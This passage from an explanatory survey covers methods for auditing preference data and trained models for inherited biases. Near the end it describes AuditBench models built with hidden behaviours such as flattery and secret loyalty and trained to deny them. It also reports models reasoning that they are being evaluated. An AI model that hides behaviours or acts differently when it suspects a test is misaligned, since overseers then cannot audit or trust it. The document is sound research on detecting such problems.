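5. The program ranks the principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the best.

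The team checks the final list of principles by having a model label new pairs using only that list, then counting how often its labels match the original ones.

Suppose a preference for longer answers applies to 60 of 100 pairs and gives the right answer on 40 and the wrong one on 20, so it scores 40 − 20 = +20. Another principle, about how to discuss one religion, applies to only 8 pairs but is right every time. The method discards it because, by default, a principle must apply to at least 10% of pairs. This keeps the list general, but an auditor worried about rare, strong preferences should lower the threshold.

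*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, January 2025) found that the proposed principles were often too specific. Under one, the judge had to choose the answer that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The paper presents two improved versions of the method. The first prompts the model for more general principles and picks the most central one in each group instead of a random one. The second also groups pairs whose answers differ in similar ways, and shows the model three such pairs at once.

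They tested the methods on three datasets. For the synthetic dataset, GPT-4o rewrote harmful answers to follow one of five known principles. The semi-synthetic dataset contained existing pairs with clearly different quality ratings. The original dataset was an unaltered sample of Anthropic's harmlessness data. The table shows how often the principles reproduced the labels on new pairs.

| Principles | Synthetic | Semi-synthetic | Original |
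|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (such as "prefer cats over dogs") | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| Findeis and colleagues' method | 92.0% | 71.2% | 60.7% |
| Better of the two improved versions | 94.0% | 76.2% | 60.8% |

The synthetic test had 50 pairs, so the improvement from 92% to 94% is a single pair. On the original data, which had 500 test pairs, the extracted principles beat principles about cats by four percentage points, and each score has a margin of error of about four points. Henneking and Beger note that the two answers in this dataset often differ very subtly, and that even people struggle to guess the labels.

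This is good evidence that the method can recover clear rules, but little evidence that it can explain ordinary preference data. This gap in the evidence matters because preference training can turn a 55% preference into a much stronger one.

The votes on individual principles are more useful for finding slight preferences. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 pairs labelled by people. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, "overly lengthy" answers won 57% of nearly 5,000 relevant pairs, about ten standard errors from an even split. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on controversial topics, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. A team that mixed the two datasets would be training on opposite preferences.

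### The auditing model's own opinions

The unrelated principles should have scored about 50% everywhere, but they scored 62.5% on the synthetic data. Henneking and Beger suspect that the judging model was reluctant to choose harmful answers, regardless of its instructions. Some of the labels that an extracted constitution seems to explain may therefore come from the auditing model's preferences.

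Findeis and colleagues tested whether a constitution, or list of principles, extracted from a dataset contains information about its labels. They reversed the labels in a dataset that people had annotated. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with an extracted one, so the principles must have contained information about the labels. But GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles, so the result depended on the model that applied them.

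The problem is worst when the auditing model also made the labels. It could then reproduce most of them without being given any principles, so its unstated assumptions would never need to appear on the list of principles. An auditor should use a model from a different family and report how well it reproduces the labels without a constitution.

Clifford and colleagues described three open problems in June 2026. The first is that nobody has a good measure of a principle's quality. They refined their principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others using examples where those principles failed. The new principles applied to more pairs and were more accurate, but agreement with the original labels rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

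Second, a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. If three less reliable principles favour answer A and the most reliable one favours B, a majority vote picks A, while a rule that follows the most reliable principle picks B. A language model given the whole list may do either. Using the same unrefined principles, a language model and a majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs. The model matched the original labels more often than the vote did (64.5% against 60.7%), perhaps because it filled gaps in the list with its own judgment. After the refinement, their agreement rose to 78% and the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared.

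Third, models disagree about what a given principle means, as described in the section on constitutions. Clifford and colleagues suggest that if a pair's reconstructed label changes when another model or voting rule applies the principles, a person should look at the pair before anyone trains on it.

### Describing the differences without asking for reasons

A language model that proposes principles may miss unexpected patterns. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search for patterns first and name them afterwards. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few features from a longer list, then learns the common kinds of difference. They use 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair.

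A language model names each feature from five examples. A second model applies the name to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if the results match the feature's activity. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to judge. They show which preferences the data could teach. If both answers to every question hedge equally, no judge can express a view on hedging. The way a pipeline generates answers therefore limits what its judges can teach. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model, which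 was asked for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In the Chatbot Arena data, Movva and colleagues also found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that the winning answer was often unsafe. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. This is the best evidence here that an audit before training can change what a model learns, although they did not test a chatbot trained with the reward model.

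The method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI, which missed the preference against refusals. The team left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

### When a principle fits but isn't the reason

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the annotators were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

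Findeis and colleagues also warn that their principles may predict the labels without having caused them. Several lists of principles can fit the data equally well. But a model trained on the labels doesn't have access to the annotators' reasons either. It could learn to avoid sustainability even where the subject matters, so a correlation is worth investigating even if it doesn't reflect what people wanted.

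An auditor can more easily establish what caused a label when an AI judge made it. The auditor can add or remove one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery, and ask the same judge again. If the judge's choice changes, either the feature or a side effect of the edit caused the change.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Some preferences may not fit into any list. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared three ways of predicting 42 kinds of real decision, such as which papers win prizes and which code a project accepts. The first used only checks run by a program, the second added written criteria applied by a language model, and the third trained a model directly on the texts and outcomes.

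The directly trained model predicted preferences best. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria and programs together captured at least 85% of the preference that this model could predict, though they fell further short on some individual tasks. In the harder fields, including fiction and peer review, the share was between 61% and 85%. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision.

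The remaining gap could exist because the team hadn't found the right criteria yet, so they estimated what they had missed from how often new criteria were still turning up. If the last round of searching improved predictions by 0.5 points, and a fifth of its proposals were new, the main part of the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2/0.8, or about 0.13 points. This assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so they added an allowance for rare exceptions. They also removed misleading cues such as the time of a post. They claim only to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, not to have proved that it is knowledge people can't express.

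These were human decisions, and the gap could be smaller for an AI judge that applies a written principle. Where the gap exists, though, a student trained on the labels can learn preferences that an auditor would not find in any list of principles. Correcting the labels to fit the list also has a drawback. Spangher and colleagues found that a preference model lost more of the unwritten preference the more it emphasised written criteria.

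All of these methods rely on the content of the examples, so they would probably miss the love of owls that one model passed to another through lists of numbers in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. A developer can at least use the record of the generator's version to spot the risk, because that kind of transfer is usually strongest between copies of the same model. If the teacher and student are the same model, the developer can have an unrelated model write the data, but must then audit that model's assumptions as well.

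## How can inherited assumptions be found in a trained model?

An audit of the data can show that every recorded path goes left, but only a test of the trained robot can show whether it will also go left in a kitchen that none of the recordings covered. If it does, the auditor still has to work out whether the habit came from the generator, because the network's design, earlier training or chance could also have produced it.

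### Swapping the generator

The strongest test is to change one thing about the generator, train several student models on each version's data, and compare them in situations with more than one good answer. If a situation has only one good answer, all competent students will choose it, and the comparison will measure only skill.

For the shelf, one version of the planner has its home position on the left and the other has the mirror image on the right. Only the cost function changes. The arm's mounting and starting positions stay the same. Setting the rest-position weight to zero would be a worse comparison, because the paths would split between two routes and the data might become harder to learn from.

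Each student gets its own random seed and its own 2,000 freshly generated paths, so that a fluke in one dataset can't pass for a property of the planner. All the students then run in the same 100 new layouts, where the two routes are about equally short and safe, and the auditor counts how often each student goes left. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference between the groups must be at least about

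$$k\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of students per planner, $m$ is the number of layouts, $p$ is the typical share of left turns, and $\sigma$ is how much students of the same planner differ from one another. The factor $k$ is about 3.2 for five students per planner and 3.0 for ten. With $p$ at 50% and $\sigma$ at 10 percentage points, the formula gives these figures:

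| Students per planner | Layouts per student | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 23 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 10 | 100 | 15 points |
| 20 | 100 | 10 points |

Doubling the number of students greatly reduces the smallest difference an auditor can detect, while using ten times as many layouts barely changes it. An auditor who treated the 500 runs from five students as independent would expect to detect a difference of 9 points, and would often mistake random variation in training for inheritance. The value of $\sigma$ here is a guess and should be replaced with an estimate from a small pilot. If the habit carries over completely, the groups will differ by nearly 100 points, and three students per group would be enough. The larger groups are for tests in unfamiliar kitchens, where the habit may be weaker.

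In a chatbot version, two models write training answers to the same prompts from the same constitution. The test could look for a habit of not naming a figure, as in Claude's advice to the power-grid architect. Six students trained on each model's answers respond to 300 questions, such as how much to save for retirement, where either a figure or a referral to an adviser would be acceptable. A program checks each response for a figure, and a person checks a sample of the program's decisions. If about 30% of responses avoid giving a figure and $\sigma$ is 3 points, the test can detect a difference of about 7 points. A third group of students, trained on answers with the habit deliberately added, would show whether the test can detect the habit.

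Tang and colleagues used similar controls in their experiments on animal preferences. When a teacher had learned its preference from documents, the control student learned from a "placebo" teacher fine-tuned on documents that didn't mention animals. In the number-list experiments, they also checked the probability of the animal's name after arithmetic questions, in case training had made the word more likely everywhere.

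Testing the teacher is no substitute for training students. When the team moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's documents to the beginning, the teacher stayed about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference.

The main drawback is cost, since few developers can afford to train a dozen copies of a large chatbot to check one suspicion. Smaller students are cheaper to train but may react differently from the large model, just as Llama and GPT-4o-mini reacted differently from each other to the same kind of biased biographies.

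### Testing one model without retraining

If there is only one trained model, an auditor can still change one feature of a situation and see whether the behaviour changes. For the shelf robot, the auditor could mirror the whole layout. A policy with no preference for either side should then take the mirrored route.

Suppose the robot mirrors its path in 64 of 100 pairs of mirrored layouts, goes left in both versions of 30 pairs, and goes right in both versions of 6. If it favored neither side, the 36 unmirrored pairs would split roughly 18 to 18, with a standard deviation of 3, so 30 is strong evidence that it favors the left. However, the arm's joints may make left turns easier. Running the planner on the same layouts with its rest-position weight set to zero would help check whether they do.

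Another option is to test the model on a conflict that the training data didn't cover. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) did this in *CUPID* with a real robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrators pulled the book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The training data contained both motions equally often, but the horizontal pull usually occurred in front of a white background. When the team tested the robot only in front of white, it succeeded in 44% of runs. It often responded to the background instead of the stacked book, pulling horizontally and making the book on top fall.

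An auditor can also compare a student's choices with those of several candidate teachers. Only questions on which the candidates disagree are informative. Suppose teachers A and B choose differently on 100 questions, and the student sides with A on 70. Some of that agreement may arise simply because A's answers are more natural, so the auditor needs an unrelated model as a baseline. If that model sides with A on 60 questions, the student's excess is only 10 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 7. The auditor would need about 400 such questions for the same excess to be convincing. Even then, the student might have learned from another model that resembles A.

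### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

*Data attribution* estimates which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. The best-known tools are *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one example were missing, without retraining it. The score for a training example $z$ and a behaviour $z'$ is

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss on a training example changes with each weight, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss over the whole dataset curves. The score is high if the same weight changes would make both the training example and the behaviour more likely, especially if those changes would barely raise the loss on the rest of the data.

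Suppose a model has two weights, the behaviour's list is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. A training path with the list (1, 0) scores 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and one with (0, 1) scores 1 × 1/1 = 1. The second path has more influence because the rest of the data constrains the first weight more strongly.

Agia and colleagues adapted this to robots. They ran a trained policy 25 times on each real task and scored each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. They estimated how much each demonstration had made the actions in each run more likely, multiplied that by the run's score, and averaged the results for each demonstration. Demonstrations that mainly made the actions in failed runs more likely got low averages, so the team removed them and retrained the policy.

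In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and moved first. The trained robot always slid the bin, which failed every time once the team shifted the weight inside it. The method could find the demonstrations behind the failures without any successful runs, and the retrained robots succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. In the book task, the success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

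Retraining is a good check because it shows that the choice of demonstrations changed the behaviour, but it doesn't confirm each demonstration's score. Two other methods, which took demonstration quality into account, treated the more varied pick-and-place recordings as worse. Robots trained on the data those methods kept still slid the bin.

These scores trace success and failure, but the same calculation could trace a preference. An auditor of the shelf robot could score each run +1 for going left and −1 for going right, then check which demonstrations support the left-hand runs.

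Attribution can also help select simulated data for a real robot. In *TUCO*, a different team from the one that studied the cylinder (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) chose simulated demonstrations that they estimated would support successful runs on the real robot. They also favoured demonstrations whose effects differed from one another, since ranking each one separately can select many near-copies. Success rates on three real tasks were 65, 35 and 80 percentage points higher than after training on the full pool. The selected data also beat a random selection of the same size, so using fewer simulated demonstrations doesn't explain the gain.

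For language models, the evidence that attribution finds the right examples is weaker. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the highest-scoring examples came from those sentences. The examples were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the pattern or fact itself, and the proportion varied with the pattern or fact tested, the size of the model and the attribution method.

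Sindlinger and colleagues review earlier results, which are similarly mixed. In models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones only 30% to 55% of the time. In another test, a standard keyword search was better at finding documents that stated a fact. But a study of grammar found that removing the most influential indirect examples hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

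Influence functions are also poorly suited to finding a habit that runs through a whole dataset. If all ten thousand paths go left, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so no path stands out. Swapping the generator would reveal the habit because it changes all the paths at once. The theory behind influence functions also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and random variation between training runs can hide the effect of a single example.

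Attribution can also start from one training example and trace the behaviours it affects. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the effects of training a model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. The internal feature that shifted most towards refusal represented requests for violent or sadistic scenes, as one would expect. But the example also had an unusual effect on a feature for figurative language about aggression. Such a result suggests where an inherited refusal might spread, but confirming it would require retraining the model without the example.

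Different attribution methods can give different answers, so an auditor should compare several. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

### Reading preferences inside the model

A model's internal activations may contain information about its preferences that a few test questions would miss. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly had a model choose which of two tasks to do, then converted the choices into a score for each task. Next, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict those scores. They call the probe's weights a *preference vector*.

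On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's scores and 0.94 with Qwen's. When the tasks also came from topics left out of its training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe given only a separate model's representation of the text did worse, so the first probe seems to have picked up more than the subject of each task.

The team then changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. The probe normally rated harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe's ranking reversed, but the text-only probe's ranking did not. The team also added the preference vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the direction and strength, Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.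 This is strong evidence that the vector affects Gemma's choices and doesn't just correlate with them.

An auditor could use such a probe to compare a student before and after training on generated data, but two results suggest caution. The same intervention didn't control Qwen's choices. When Gilg and colleagues compared the ordinary Qwen with a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, a probe trained on either one predicted almost nothing about the other. A student would inherit a preference through fine-tuning, so the auditor may have to train a new probe on the student's own choices.

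Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied what preference training changes inside a model. They kept two small Gemma models frozen and trained an adapter that could only strengthen or weaken features found by a sparse autoencoder. The preference labels came from a reward model. A language model then used the features' descriptions to sort them into groups, including one for style, such as punctuation and lists, and one for concepts such as honesty and safety.

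The adapter increased the share of active features related to style by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and cut the share related to honesty and safety by about half. To test which changes mattered, the team switched off the adapter's effect on each group of features in turn. In the smaller model, the preference loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style changes, but only to 2.63 without the honesty and safety changes. In the larger model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the honesty and safety changes.

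They also trained new adapters that couldn't change style features. Scores on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model, but only from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one. This supports the idea that these preference labels rewarded presentation more than honesty. But the result may not apply to ordinary preference training, because the adapter badly damaged the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on a general chat benchmark fell from 35% to 0.2%. The automatic sorting of features also agreed only moderately with human sorting.

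### Searching for planted behaviours

The best way to test an audit is to run it on a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. The team also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour when asked.

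The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

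Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations did less well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and trying to steer the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use or couldn't separate from noise.

Models trained on documents were much easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and most of the best tools' gains came from the document-trained models. This suggests that inherited assumptions will be harder to find, because planners, driving experts and most model-written datasets provide demonstrations.

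The success rates are also generous, because one correct guess in ten counted as a success. In a real audit, the auditor wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right, or whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all. But a student model that inherited a habit by accident usually hasn't been trained to deny it, so asking it directly may be more useful than it was here.

### What can mislead an audit

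A model can pass a test because its training data contained similar scenarios, as Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset did. An auditor should therefore write some tests after the training data is final and include situations that differ in subject and format.

A judge related to the generator can also hide an inherited habit, because of the preference leakage described earlier. Where possible, the auditor should use a measure that needs no judge, such as the number of left turns, the clearance in centimetres or the number of answers that contain a figure.

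An audit of a recent language model can also fail because the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

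A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently because of it, but the suspicion greatly reduces what an auditor can conclude from good behaviour. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 500 test cases. If those cases represent ordinary use, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.6%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 20 cases show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper limit rises to about 14%. Those 20 may also be unusual, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

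Developers have published little about how much such suspicions change behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal state, and in 43% of transcripts these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

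Researchers can suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside auditors need access to models' internals partly so they can run this check. Researchers can also use ordinary requests from real users, which look less like a test.

The problem probably matters less for habits that a model is unlikely to hide. A robot arm trained on planner data has no concept of an audit, and a chatbot has no obvious reason to hide that it avoids naming figures. But if a prompt looks like a safety test, the chatbot might respond more cautiously than usual, which would make that habit look stronger than it is.
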